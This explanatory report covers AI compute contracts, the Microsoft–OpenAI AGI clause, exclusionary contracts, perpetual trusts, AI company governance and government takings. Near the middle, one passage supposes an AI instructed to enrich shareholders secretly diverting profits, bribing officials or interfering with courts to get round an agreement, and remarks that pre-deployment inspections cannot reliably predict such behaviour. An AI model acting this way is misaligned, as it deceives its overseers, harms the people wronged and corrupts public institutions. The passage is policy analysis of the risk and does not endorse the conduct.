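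How long such contracts would hold a rival back depends on how quickly suppliers can expand. A new chip factory takes several years to build, and large data centres often wait years for a grid connection. Until then, nobody else can use what one buyer has reserved. In October 2025 OpenAI signed letters of intent with the memory makers Samsung and SK Hynix for up to 900,000 wafers of memory chips a month, which press reports put at about 40% of world output. But orders on that scale also raise prices and encourage suppliers to build more factories, so the shortage may end once those are built.

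Letters of intent also usually leave both sides free to change their minds. Nvidia signed one to invest $100 billion in OpenAI but ended up with a $30 billion stake, according to Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026).

### What AI companies have agreed to buy

By value, OpenAI and Anthropic hold most of the signed contracts for AI computing power. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) puts OpenAI's mid-November total at $730.4 billion and Anthropic's at $671.5 billion. These are face values, and some are upper limits that the buyer may never reach. They also leave out the computing power that Google and other large companies build for themselves, so the two companies' share of the world's supply is much smaller than 89%.

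The table shows the largest of these contracts and one long purchase of nuclear power.

| Buyer | Supplier | Value | Period | How the buyer can leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only after a serious breach by the supplier |
| Anthropic | Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only after a serious breach by the supplier |
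| Anthropic | Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | After a serious breach, or for capacity that never arrives |
| Anthropic | SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | On 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| OpenAI | Oracle | More than $300 billion | Five years | Not public |
| OpenAI | Microsoft | $250 billion | Not public | Not public |
| OpenAI | Amazon | $138 billion | Eight years for $100 billion of it | Not public |
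| Microsoft | Constellation | Not public (about 835 megawatts) | 20 years | Not public |

Anthropic disclosed its contract terms in the documents it filed before listing its shares. The figures for Google, Amazon and Microsoft come from its filing of 2 November, summarised by Sean (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. All three contracts are *take-or-pay*, so Anthropic owes the minimum whether or not it uses the capacity. The agreements with SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI business, are much looser, because either side can cancel them once the initial periods end in January and March 2027, as Zinner (2026) notes in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*. Anthropic may therefore end up paying far less than $120.5 billion.

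Anthropic's customers have made much weaker promises to it than it has made to its computing suppliers. Many customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). At the end of June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of future revenue under contract, while its minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft alone come to $276.2 billion. If demand fell or computing power became much cheaper, the supply contracts would hurt Anthropic more than its rivals.

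Less is known about OpenAI because it has not published a filing. Fortune (2025) reported the Oracle deal, which covers up to 4.5 gigawatts of data centres. OpenAI (2026) announced in February that it was adding $100 billion to an existing $38 billion contract with Amazon. AIStockWire found no public document showing whether OpenAI can cancel $688 billion of its commitments. The suppliers also have to deliver what they promised, and Oracle announced in November that it had raised all the money it needed to fulfil its OpenAI contract.

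Microsoft signed the nuclear contract in September 2024, agreeing to buy the output of the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The reactor closed in 2019, and its owner, Constellation, plans to restart it in 2027. The companies did not disclose the price. At an illustrative $100 per megawatt-hour, Microsoft would pay about $660 million a year, or $13 billion over the contract, if the reactor ran 90% of the time.

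Microsoft's purchase would add electricity to the grid, because the reactor would otherwise have stayed closed. Amazon's 2025 contract with Talen Energy instead covers 1,920 megawatts, until 2042, from a Pennsylvania nuclear plant that was already running. Talen expects about $18 billion from it. Contracts like this leave less of the existing supply for other buyers.

### The clause that would have ended Microsoft's rights at AGI

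Microsoft's contract with OpenAI was meant to stop applying once OpenAI built AGI, so Microsoft's commercial rights would not cover it. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces this idea to 2019, when Microsoft first invested and OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies".

The two companies then needed a way to tell when AGI had arrived. OpenAI's charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which would be very hard for a court to apply. According to documents reported in 2024, the companies had agreed in 2023 that AGI would count as achieved once OpenAI had systems that could generate the maximum profits it owed its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

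The clause gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to dispute it. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration (Microsoft, 2025). They also extended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products, including models built after AGI, until 2032. Microsoft would still have lost its share of OpenAI's revenue once the panel verified AGI. Its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would have ended then or in 2030, whichever came first.

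In April 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI replaced the remaining AGI conditions with dates. Microsoft keeps its licence until 2032, but OpenAI can license the same technology to others. OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of revenue until 2030, up to a cap, and OpenAI (2026) describes these payments as "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison concluded that the AGI clause was gone, and The Decoder reported the same.

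Microsoft also lost its exclusive position. In January 2025, it said that OpenAI's programming interface would be available only on Microsoft's cloud until 2030 (Microsoft 2025). Under the April 2026 terms, OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud company. Microsoft's stake in OpenAI has no end date, so the stake may preserve more of the gains from Microsoft's early investment than the contract does.

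### Why a customer might agree to keep a rival out

In *Contracts as a Barrier to Entry* (1987), the economists Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton explain why a customer might sign a contract that keeps out a cheaper supplier. Suppose a hospital values an AI service at $1 million, and the leading company can supply it at a cost of $500,000. A rival may enter the market later, and its cost is equally likely to be any amount between zero and $1 million.

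Without a contract, the rival enters only if its cost is below 1/2, because otherwise the leader could undercut it. The chance of entry is therefore 1/2. If the rival enters, competition pushes the price down to 1/2, the lowest price at which the leader would still sell. If it stays out, the leader charges 1. The hospital pays 3/4 on average, which leaves it a gain of 1/4.

Now suppose the leader offers the hospital a contract before anyone knows the rival's cost. The price is 3/4, and the hospital must pay the leader 1/2 if it buys elsewhere. The hospital will switch only if the rival charges 1/4 or less, since 1/4 plus the exit payment equals the contract price. A rival with a cost above 1/4 can't charge that little without losing money, so the chance of entry falls to 1/4. The hospital pays 3/4 in total whether it stays or switches, so signing leaves it no worse off.

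| | No contract | Contract at 3/4 with an exit payment of 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the rival enters | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Hospital's expected gain | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Leader's expected profit | 1/4 | 5/16 |
| Rival's expected profit | 1/8 | 1/32 |
| Total | 20/32 | 19/32 |

The leader's extra profit comes from the rival, which has to cut its price far enough to cover the hospital's exit payment. The total falls because rivals with costs between 1/4 and 1/2 stay out, even though they could do the work more cheaply than the leader. If the leader passed some of its extra profit to the hospital through a slightly lower price, the hospital would prefer to sign.

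Kahn reports that Anthropic has been moving business customers towards multi-year contracts that they can't cancel, with a minimum spend in return for lower prices. Long-term contracts can also hinder rivals when the leader is the buyer. If a chipmaker owes the leader a large payment for selling its chips to anyone else, a rival has to offer the chipmaker the contract price plus that payment.

The barrier is weaker if the parties can renegotiate after the rival appears. Suppose the rival's cost turns out to be 0.40. Under the contract it would stay out, and the leader would earn 0.25. All three parties would be better off if the leader accepted an exit payment of 0.30 and the rival charged 0.43. The hospital would pay 0.73 instead of 0.75, the leader would earn 0.30 instead of 0.25, and the rival would earn 0.03 instead of nothing. The economists Kathryn Spier and Michael Whinston showed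 in 1995 that renegotiation removes the barrier in the basic model. They also found that large exit payments can still keep out efficient rivals when the incumbent can invest beforehand in lowering its own costs. An AI company with its own data centres could make such investments.

Excluding a rival can be profitable for the leader when there are several customers, even if it wouldn't be with one. Suppose a rival must win at least two of three customers to cover the cost of training its model. Each customer would save 10 if the rival entered, and the leader would earn an extra 8 from each customer if the rival stayed out. With only one customer, the leader would have to pay 10 to gain 8, so it would lose 2. With three, it can keep the rival out by paying two of them 10 each to sign exclusive contracts, and it earns an extra 24 from all three. Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley developed this argument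 in *Naked Exclusion* (1991), and Segal and Whinston later corrected and extended it.

Long contracts with customers would be less effective at shutting out open-weight models. A company such as Amazon can release a model for free and make its money from cloud services, so it doesn't need a minimum number of customers for the model. Such contracts would do more to exclude start-ups that have to fund a model by selling access to it.

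### How contracts end

American courts might not enforce the exit payment in the Aghion–Bolton example, because they generally reject an agreed payment as a penalty if it is far larger than a reasonable estimate of the loss. The leader loses a profit of 1/4 when the hospital leaves, so a payment of 1/2 is twice its loss. If the payment were 1/4, any rival with a cost below 1/2 could enter, just as if there were no contract.

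Take-or-pay contracts often fall outside this rule, because many American courts treat the minimum payment as one of two ways to perform the contract, not as compensation for breaking it. Such a contract can be a stronger barrier than the one in the model, because if an AI company must pay for a certain amount of computing power whether or not it uses it, a new cloud supplier could win that part of its business only by charging almost nothing.

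A supplier that breaks a contract usually has to pay the buyer the difference between the market price and the contract price. If a leader had reserved computing power cheaply and the price then rose tenfold, it could claim most of the gain in money but might not get the hardware. But courts sometimes order delivery when the buyer can't find a substitute. In *Laclede Gas v. Amoco* (1975), a federal appeals court ordered Amoco to keep supplying propane because Laclede probably couldn't have found another long-term supplier. An AI company could make the same argument during a chip shortage.

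A supplier can escape liability if performance becomes impracticable because of an event that both sides had assumed would not happen. The standard is high, as Westinghouse found in the 1970s. To help sell nuclear reactors, it had promised electricity companies uranium at prices that averaged about $9.50 a pound, but it had not bought most of that uranium. By September 1975 the market price was around $26, and Westinghouse announced that it would not deliver about 70 million pounds. The price later passed $40, at which point buying the missing uranium would have cost roughly $2 billion more than customers had agreed to pay.

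The electricity companies sued. In 1978 a federal judge in Virginia ruled that Westinghouse had not shown it was entitled to be excused. Most buyers settled for a mixture of cash, uranium, and cheaper equipment and services, and some litigation continued in 1981. The contracts were enforceable, but the buyers didn't receive the uranium they had ordered and waited years for compensation. Compensation that arrives six years later may be worth very little to a company trying to keep a lead of a few years.

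A company can also get out of a contract through bankruptcy. American law lets a bankrupt company *reject* a contract that both sides still have to perform. Rejection counts as a breach, but the other side's claim for damages normally ranks with those of unsecured creditors, who may receive only a small part of what they are owed. The law also caps a landlord's claim for future rent at the greater of one year's rent or 15% of the remaining lease, up to three years. If an AI company went bankrupt at the start of a 15-year data centre lease, the landlord could claim only about two and a quarter years of future rent.

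A bankrupt company can usually keep its good contracts or sell them, so a contract can outlast the company that signed it. If a bankrupt AI leader had a contract to buy electricity at half the current price, its creditors would want that contract to go to the highest bidder, who might be a rival. A legislature can override private contracts, within constitutional limits.

### When exclusion breaks antitrust law

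American antitrust law doesn't ban contracts simply because they are long. In *Tampa Electric v. Nashville Coal* (1961), an electricity company had agreed to buy all of a new power station's coal from one supplier for twenty years. The supplier tried to get out of the contract by arguing that the deal illegally excluded competing coal companies. The Supreme Court disagreed because the contract covered less than 1% of the relevant coal market.

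United Shoe Machinery, formed in 1899, had a much larger share, supplying at least 75% of the American market for shoemaking machines. It refused to sell its most important machines and leased them for ten years at a time. Customers had to use a leased machine whenever they had work it could do. Ending a lease early generally cost them more if they were switching to a competitor's machine than if they were taking another from United. Repairs came free with the lease, so independent repair companies had little chance to grow.

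In 1953 Judge Charles Wyzanski held that United had illegally monopolised the market. He accepted that most of these practices would have been lawful for a smaller company. He refused the government's request to split United into three, partly because it made all its machines at one factory. Instead he limited leases to five years, ended the requirement that customers use United's machines for all suitable work, and ordered the company to offer its machines for sale and charge separately for repairs. In 1968 the Supreme Court ruled that a judge could order stronger measures if the original ones had not restored competition, and in 1969 United agreed to cut its market share to no more than a third.

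The economists Scott Masten and Edward Snyder later argued that the leases had a legitimate purpose. Shoemakers couldn't easily judge a machine's quality in advance, and leasing machines with free repairs gave the supplier a reason to make them reliable. AI companies could defend multi-year contracts in the same way, since customers also find it hard to judge how a model will perform in their business. Even without that defence, the government's case took more than five years to reach a judgment, and by then United had been leasing machines for half a century. An AI lead could be over before a court decided whether the leader's contracts were legal.

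A leader might instead make suppliers promise not to serve its competitors. In the early twentieth century, several power companies promised the aluminium producer Alcoa that they would not supply electricity to other aluminium makers. A federal court order ended those promises in 1912. John Lopatka and Paul Godek re-examined the case in 1992 and argued that the promises had probably done little harm because rivals could generate power at many other sites. A similar promise from the only maker of an essential chip would be much more damaging.

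Ordinary contracts for large quantities of chips are harder to challenge, because the leader can say that it wants to use the chips. In *Weyerhaeuser v. Ross-Simmons* (2007), a sawmill accused a larger competitor of bidding up the price of logs to drive it out of business. The Supreme Court held that the sawmill had to show that the larger company had bid so much for logs that it lost money on the timber, and that it was likely to recover those losses later. An AI company that made a profit on every chip it bought would probably not be liable under this test, even if rivals couldn't get enough chips. Paying for exclusivity is riskier for a dominant company. In 2024, a court ruled that Google's contracts to be the default search engine violated antitrust law.

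No AI developer seems to have bought enough of the world's computing power to exclude the others. OpenAI and Anthropic compete with each other, and three of their main suppliers, Microsoft, Google and Amazon, develop their own models. The danger would be greater if one developer moved far ahead and used its revenue to outbid everyone else for several years of production.

### Agreements about what comes after AGI

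The AGI clause was an agreement about who would own a technology that did not yet exist. Governments could make similar agreements on a much larger scale. Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* argues that some of these are possible only while nobody knows who will come out ahead. Similarly, nobody will insure a house against a fire that has already happened.

Suppose the United States and China each have an even chance of ending up with 90% of the world's resources while the other gets 10%, and each values its share at the square root of that share, so that the first tenth matters more than the last. The gamble is worth (√0.9 + √0.1)/2, or about 0.63, to each country. A guaranteed 40% is worth the same, since √0.4 is also about 0.63. Both countries should therefore prefer an equal split to the gamble, and any guaranteed split that gives each of them between 40%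 and 60% would leave both better off.

If one country later became 90% likely to win, it would accept no less than about 78%, and the other would concede no more than about 86%. The range of possible agreements would narrow from 20 percentage points to about 7. Once the winner was certain, it would have no selfish reason to share anything. The calculation assumes that each country mainly wants enough resources for itself. A government that cared only about having more than its rival would gain nothing from a deal, because any improvement for one side would be a loss for the other.

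Forethought describes two other kinds of deal. People who don't mind risk could insure more cautious people against society turning out much poorer than expected. People could also trade influence based on which moral view turns out to be right, as judged by an advanced AI that both sides trust. For example, someone who cares about the future mainly if animals matter morally could accept less influence if animals turn out not to matter, in exchange for more if they do.

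Courts might not enforce such agreements. Forethought expects that much future wealth could arrive as a windfall, and says that common-law courts typically don't enforce contracts over future income. That claim is too broad for ordinary business, where companies routinely sell rights to future royalties, but enforcement is a serious problem for someone trying to sell a share of a payment that no government has yet promised. Deals between countries would need treaties. One reader replied that stronger parties have often broken earlier promises, and that the hard part is making sure the winner still pays.

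Advanced AI could make it easier to cheat on agreements. Suppose two AI companies agree to share their profits so that neither has to cut corners on safety to win a race. If one instructs its AI to make its shareholders as rich as possible, the AI could set up a hidden business and send its profits straight to the shareholders. The money would never pass through the company that signed the agreement, so the other company would struggle to claim a share even if it found out. The AI might also bribe officials or interfere with a court case. A company that expects this has little reason to sign. The same problem would affect the Windfall Clause, a proposal for AI companies to promise in advance to give away part of any enormous profits.

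The companies could try to prevent this by agreeing to use only AIs that they have trained to obey the law and told to treat the agreement as binding. A neutral inspector, sworn to secrecy, could examine the AIs before either company used them. The companies could also agree that neither would use an AI lawyer in a dispute unless the other had access to the same one. All of this depends on the inspector correctly predicting how a very capable AI will behave after the inspection, and current tests aren't reliable enough for that.

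Early agreements could also do lasting harm if people sign away too much before they understand the consequences, especially if they can no longer earn a living by working. Forethought suggests testing whether people understand what they are signing, limiting how much of their future resources they can stake, and cancelling deals that were clearly misguided when they were signed. But if the losing side can ask for cancellation later, the other side has less reason to rely on the deal.

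## Can trusts and foundations hold AI wealth for generations?

When the people who own shares and sign contracts die, their heirs may sell the assets, quarrel over them or go bankrupt, and taxes take part of a large estate. A trust can prevent much of this because trustees own the property on behalf of its beneficiaries, and new trustees can take over when old ones die.

### How a trust keeps a fortune together

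Suppose the founder of a small AI company puts $10 million of its shares into a trust for her descendants, with a South Dakota trust company as trustee. The trustee votes the shares and decides whether to sell them and how much to pay each descendant. The descendants can't demand the shares, so a reckless grandson can waste only what the trustee pays him.

American trusts usually contain a *spendthrift clause*, which stops beneficiaries from selling or pledging their rights and keeps most creditors from reaching the money until the trustee pays it out. Traditionally, people couldn't use a trust to protect their own money from their creditors, but since 1997 some states have allowed it.

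The trust also avoids estate tax. When someone dies, the United States taxes the property they could pass on to others, at rates of up to 40% on the amount above an exemption. If a daughter received income from a trust all her life but never owned the fund, no estate tax is due on the fund when she dies. Families once used this to pass funds through several generations untaxed. In 1986 Congress introduced the present generation-skipping transfer tax, which generally applies the top estate tax rate when trust property passes to grandchildren or later descendants.

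But each person can exempt a fixed sum from this tax, originally $1 million and $15 million in 2026. The exemption also covers all later growth in the trust, and because Congress set no time limit, it lasts as long as state law lets the trust last (Sitkoff and Schanzenbach 2005, *Jurisdictional Competition for Trust Funds*). If $15 million grew by 5% a year after income tax, it would reach about $2 billion in a century. Three rounds of tax at 40% would have left about $430 million.

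The exemption is worth most to people who use it before their assets rise in value. If the founder's $10 million of shares rose a thousandfold, the trust would hold $10 billion, all of it exempt. A founder who waited until the shares were worth $10 billion could exempt only $15 million worth.

### The rule against perpetuities and its repeal

The common law used to stop such trusts from lasting forever. Under the rule against perpetuities, a gift is valid only if it is certain to *vest* or fail no later than 21 years after the death of someone who was alive when the donor made it. A gift vests when it belongs to an identified person with no conditions left to meet.

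For example, suppose a man's will leaves shares in trust for his daughter Anna for life, and then for those of her children who reach 21. The gift to the children is valid because Anna is alive when he dies, and each of her children will have turned 21 or died within 21 years of her death. If the will says 30 instead of 21, the gift to the children fails under the traditional rule. Anna might have another child after her father's death and die when that child is one, 29 years before the child could turn 30.

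The rule against perpetuities let people control property during the lives of relatives they might have known, plus the childhood of the next generation. It didn't set a maximum length for trusts, but once every beneficiary was identifiable, they could agree to end the trust and divide the money.

Lawyers found they could stretch the period to about a century by naming a dozen healthy babies from long-lived families and having the trust last until 21 years after the last of them died. In 1986 a model law offered states a simpler alternative of 90 years, and about half of them adopted some version of it.

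Other states dropped the rule against perpetuities altogether for trusts. South Dakota did so in 1983 and Delaware in 1995 (for property other than land). *Perpetuities, Taxes, and Asset Protection* (Sitkoff and Schanzenbach, 2008) reports that only three states had done so before 1986, but nearly half had by 2008. Florida and Wyoming now allow trusts to last 1,000 years.

Sitkoff and Schanzenbach tested whether abolishing the rule attracted trust money to a state. Using the annual reports that banks and trust companies file with federal regulators, they compared changes in trust assets in states that abolished the rule with changes over the same years in states that kept it. By 2003, abolition had increased a state's reported trust assets by about $6 billion on average, or 20%, and its average account size by about $200,000. Seventeen states had abolished the rule by then, which implies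 that roughly $100 billion had moved, about a tenth of all the trust assets in the reports. The reports leave out trusts run by relatives or family lawyers, so the total may have been larger.

Only states that didn't tax the income of out-of-state families' trusts gained measurably. The average gain was about $13 billion per state, according to law professor Jim Lindgren's summary of a draft of the study. Those states' governments collected little from the new business, but local lawyers and bankers earned fees from it, which gave them good reason to lobby for the change.

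Tax also seems to explain why families wanted perpetual trusts. Schanzenbach and Sitkoff (2006), in *Perpetuities or Taxes?*, found that abolishing the rule brought a state no extra trust business before the 1986 tax. Apparently, few rich people cared enough about controlling their distant descendants to move their money for that reason alone. If Congress limited the exemption to, say, 90 years, demand for perpetual trusts might fall sharply. But a founder who wanted to keep control of an AI company could still create one.

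South Dakota became the leading centre for the business. In 2021 the Pandora Papers, a leak of records from offshore finance firms, drew attention to the roughly $360 billion held by trust companies there. Kraning's *Trust the Process* describes the state as an onshore tax haven that attracts foreign elites as well as American billionaires. A state that restored the rule would probably lose this business, so individual states have little reason to do so.

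### Three attempts to let money grow for generations

Peter Thellusson, a London merchant who died in 1797, left most of a fortune of more than £600,000 to grow untouched until all his sons, grandsons and great-grandsons alive at his death had died, when their heirs would receive it. One estimate put the eventual sum at over £14 million, and others were much higher, so people feared that a single family could become dangerously powerful. The courts upheld the will because it complied with the rule against perpetuities.

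Parliament responded with the Accumulations Act 1800, which generally stopped anyone else from letting income build up for more than 21 years after their death. It didn't apply to Thellusson's own will. The last of the measuring lives ended in 1856, and the heirs then fought over who should inherit until the House of Lords decided in 1859. Legal and management costs had eaten up so much that they received little more than Thellusson had left. The Act prevented imitators, but it was costs that defeated the original plan. (Britain has since lifted the limit for most private trusts and lets new trusts last 125 years.)

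When Benjamin Franklin died in 1790, he left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia to lend to young tradesmen at 5% interest for 100 years. The cities were then to spend most of the money on public works and lend out the rest for another century. Franklin calculated that each fund would end up with about £4 million, or $18 million at the exchange rate of the time. Both funds lasted the full 200 years, but in 1990 Boston's had about $5 million and Philadelphia's a little over $2 million. They fell short because some borrowers didn't repay their loans, fewer tradesmen wanted loans as factories replaced small workshops, and managers moved much of the money into investments that earned less than Franklin had assumed.

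From the 1930s onwards, Jonathan Holdeen, a New York lawyer, created a series of trusts that were to grow for between 500 and 1,000 years and then pay for the government of Pennsylvania, so that nobody there would have to pay taxes. At 4% a year, $1 million would grow to about $330 trillion in 500 years. The rule against perpetuities didn't prevent a charitable trust from lasting that long, but courts can refuse to let a charity accumulate income for an unreasonable time. In 1979 Pennsylvania's Supreme Court upheld a ruling that the trustees had to pay out the income every year, instead of accumulating it, to a Unitarian organisation that Holdeen had also named as a beneficiary.

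A trust created now would avoid some of these problems, because index funds are cheap and spread the risk over thousands of companies. But if a fund earned 5% a year before fees, a yearly fee of 1% would leave it more than 60% smaller after a century than it would have been without the fee. Most modern family trusts also pay money out, which slows their growth. If every descendant has two children, 32 people share the income by the fifth generation, though the trustee still controls the whole fund.

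### Foundations that control companies

Some charitable bodies have kept control of large companies for a century or more. The Carlsberg Foundation, created in 1876, still controls the Danish brewer, and the Novo Nordisk Foundation holds 28% of the shares in the drug company but about 77% of the votes. In the United States, Milton Hershey gave his chocolate company's shares to a trust for a school in 1918, and the trust still has most of the votes.

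In 2002, the trustees of the charitable trust that controls Hershey tried to sell the company. Pennsylvania's attorney general, who supervises the state's charities, persuaded a court to block the sale, and the trustees gave up. The trust kept control because a public official wanted to protect the local economy.

American law makes this arrangement hard to copy. Since 1969, a private foundation and its insiders together generally can't own more than 20% of a company's voting shares, and the foundation must give away about 5% of its investment assets each year. Hershey's trust is exempt because it supports a school. Anthropic and OpenAI each found another way to have a body with a public mission choose directors.

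### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's trust owns a special share that elects directors but has no claim on profits, so the trust doesn't hold wealth. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the trust elects four of the company's seven directors, while the founders' voting majority lets them choose the other three. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the prospectus gives the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy, so they influence the company mainly through the directors they choose.

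Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees in 2023, but the trustees now choose their own successors by majority vote. They serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit. They must notify a committee of Anthropic's board before making an appointment, and Anthropic describes the process as a consultation with the company.

Anthropic's board can challenge the trust's decisions on one of the trust's four board seats. If the trust chooses a director for that seat or decides to remove that director without cause, the board's nominating committee can reject the decision and put it to a vote of employees, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report.

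Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a *purpose trust* under Delaware law. Its stated purpose is the same as the company's, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Although the trust is meant to benefit everyone, it has no human beneficiaries who could sue if the trustees ignored that purpose. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), the company and groups of large, long-standing shareholders can enforce the trust.

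The rules for changing the trust are harder to establish. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) called the trust an experiment and said that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change it without the trustees' consent. The required majority would rise as the trust gained power. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that outsiders couldn't judge the trust's strength because Anthropic hadn't published the details. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) examined the charter shortly before the company listed its shares and found no way for shareholders to override the trust, so any such power had to be in a trust agreement that was still secret.

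The law professor Jesse Fried sees the shareholders' power as an advantage. In an interview reported by Gioino (2026), in *Harvard Law*, he argued that trustees who know investors can dismiss them will push the company in a certain direction but not too far. He said this in June 2026, before the founders received a voting majority, which meant outside shareholders could no longer assemble even a simple majority of the general votes without them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the new terms as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust, but he expects the trust to run the company once enough founders have left.

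For now, the arrangement protects the founders' control at least as much as it protects the mission. If the founders leave, control passes to whoever the trustees are at the time. The first five trustees included Paul Christiano, who founded a research group on AI safety, and Jason Matheny, the head of RAND. By October 2026, only the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, remained from that group. His fellow trustees were then Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US central bank, Richard Fontaine, a national security expert, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks the trust now looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety. The new trustees may well do the job better, but they could interpret the same sentence about humanity's benefit very differently.

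### The OpenAI Foundation

After OpenAI's $122 billion funding round, the OpenAI Foundation's stake of roughly 22% would have been worth nearly $190 billion. The foundation will receive additional shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. It also appoints all of the company's directors and can remove any of them.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California had a say in this arrangement because they supervise charities, and OpenAI had begun as one. They agreed, on several conditions, not to oppose the company's October 2025 reorganisation. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not the shareholders' financial interests. A foundation committee can stop the release of a model, and its chair may attend the company's board meetings but not sit on the board. Within a year, at least two of the foundation's directors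 had to be people who were not also company directors. OpenAI must also give the attorneys general advance notice of major governance changes.

Fried doubts that the foundation's directors are much more constrained than the board that dismissed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in November 2023. Nearly all of them also sit on the company's board, which Fried says Altman selected. He doesn't expect the directors to do anything reckless soon, but thinks people should judge such a structure by how it would work decades later, with others in charge. He wouldn't be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to relax the terms so it could list its shares.

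Altman's 2023 dismissal is the best evidence of how much control these legal powers give in practice. Stokel-Walker (2026) recounts in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that Altman returned four days later, after a revolt by employees and pressure from investors, and that most of the directors who had removed him left. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees had threatened to go to Microsoft. The board had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but the company would have been worth very little without its staff.

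The ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's had a similar experience. Unilever agreed to let independent directors protect the brand's social mission and choose their own successors when it bought the company in 2000. In 2021 those directors refused to renew the licence of the company that sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and several American states sold their pension funds' Unilever investments. In 2022 Unilever overrode the directors and gave the Israeli company permanent rights, the outcome they had tried to prevent. Fried and his co-author, Idan Reiter, use the term "Ben & Jerry's risk" for the danger that a mission's guardians may hurt both the investors and the mission.

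Both cases involved people who could leave or fight back. If AI did most of the work at an AI company, the staff's threat to resign would matter much less, and the legal right to appoint directors would matter more. Bodies that looked weak in 2023 could then have a great deal of power, and fewer people could check them.

### Trustees who don't die

In a Forethought essay on lasting influence, MacAskill calls death a "natural brake" on entrenched values and power. Leaders die, they can't fully determine what the next generation believes, and the institutions they leave behind drift from their aims. He argues that AGI could remove all of these limits.

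MacAskill describes how a government that dominated the world might make a constitution permanent. It would train an AI to understand the text and aim to enforce it, then put that AI in charge of the police and the army. It would store copies in several places, so that no accident could destroy them all. As the AI's successors learned and changed, the government could reload the original to check that they still had the same aims. He compares this to asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what the American Constitution meant.

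The same method could work on a smaller scale for a trust. A founder could train an AI on detailed instructions for managing the fund and choosing directors, and future trustees could consult the original version whenever they disagreed. It wouldn't favour one branch of the family or lose interest in the founder's aims. The law generally requires a trustee to be a person or a company, but a trust company could promise to follow the AI's advice.

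MacAskill assumes that AGI arrives in our lifetimes, that it leads to very rapid technological progress, and that developers can give an AI precisely the aims they intend. In his example, the AI also controls the police and the army, a power no private trust has. An AI trustee might have prevented the bad loans and poor investments that held back Franklin's funds and kept Thellusson's management costs down. But it could not have overruled the Pennsylvania court that stopped Holdeen's trusts, or prevented Parliament from passing a law in 1800.

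Existing law would also preserve wealth for longer if people stopped ageing. Trammell and Patel suggest that if the rich never died, some of the shocks that used to reduce inequality, such as wasteful heirs, could disappear. A founder who never died would never owe estate tax and would need no trust to avoid it. The traditional rule against perpetuities would no longer limit trusts, because it counts 21 years from the death of someone alive when the trust began. If Anna never died, her father's trust could last forever even in a state that had kept the rule. The Anthropic founders' special voting power, which ends only when fewer than three of them remain, might also last forever if they stopped ageing and stayed at the company.

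## What may a government lawfully take back or change?

Parliament needed only one Act to stop people from copying Peter Thellusson's will, and no British court could strike that Act down. American legislatures have less freedom because the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government to take private property for public use "without just compensation", and the Supreme Court holds the states to the same rule. An American government can therefore take nearly anything it pays for. How much it can do without paying depends on whether it acquires the property, restricts its use, taxes it, or changes the contract or charter behind it.

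### Acquiring the property

Governments can force owners to sell their property, a power called eminent domain. The Fifth Amendment's words "public use" hardly limit this power, because courts mostly let legislatures decide what the public needs, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Takings Clause of the Constitution* (2023) explains. In *Kelo v. City of New London* (2005), the Supreme Court even let a city take land for private redevelopment because the city hoped to revive its economy. Congress would have little trouble justifying the forced purchase of an AI company as a public use.

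If a government takes property without offering to pay, the owner can sue for compensation, however small the loss. In *Loretto v. Teleprompter* (1982), the Supreme Court found a taking where New York had made landlords accept cable television equipment that occupied about 1½ cubic feet of each building. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), it applied the same rule to raisins that growers had to hand over to the government. A law that transferred half of an AI company's shares to the Treasury would almost certainly be a taking too.

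The owners probably couldn't stop the transfer, though. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court held that a judge should not have blocked parts of a federal pesticide law as an uncompensated taking, because Monsanto could sue the government for compensation afterwards.

A president who acts without Congress has much less power. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered the seizure of most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him six to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). Only two justices in the majority said that a president always needs specific authority for a seizure, and the others left some room for emergencies.

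*Youngstown* limits who can order a seizure, and Congress could have given Truman the power to seize the steel mills. It has already given presidents a milder power through the Defense Production Act, which lets them make companies accept government orders and fill them first. That could give the army priority access to an AI company's computing power without the government owning any shares.

### What compensation leaves the owner with

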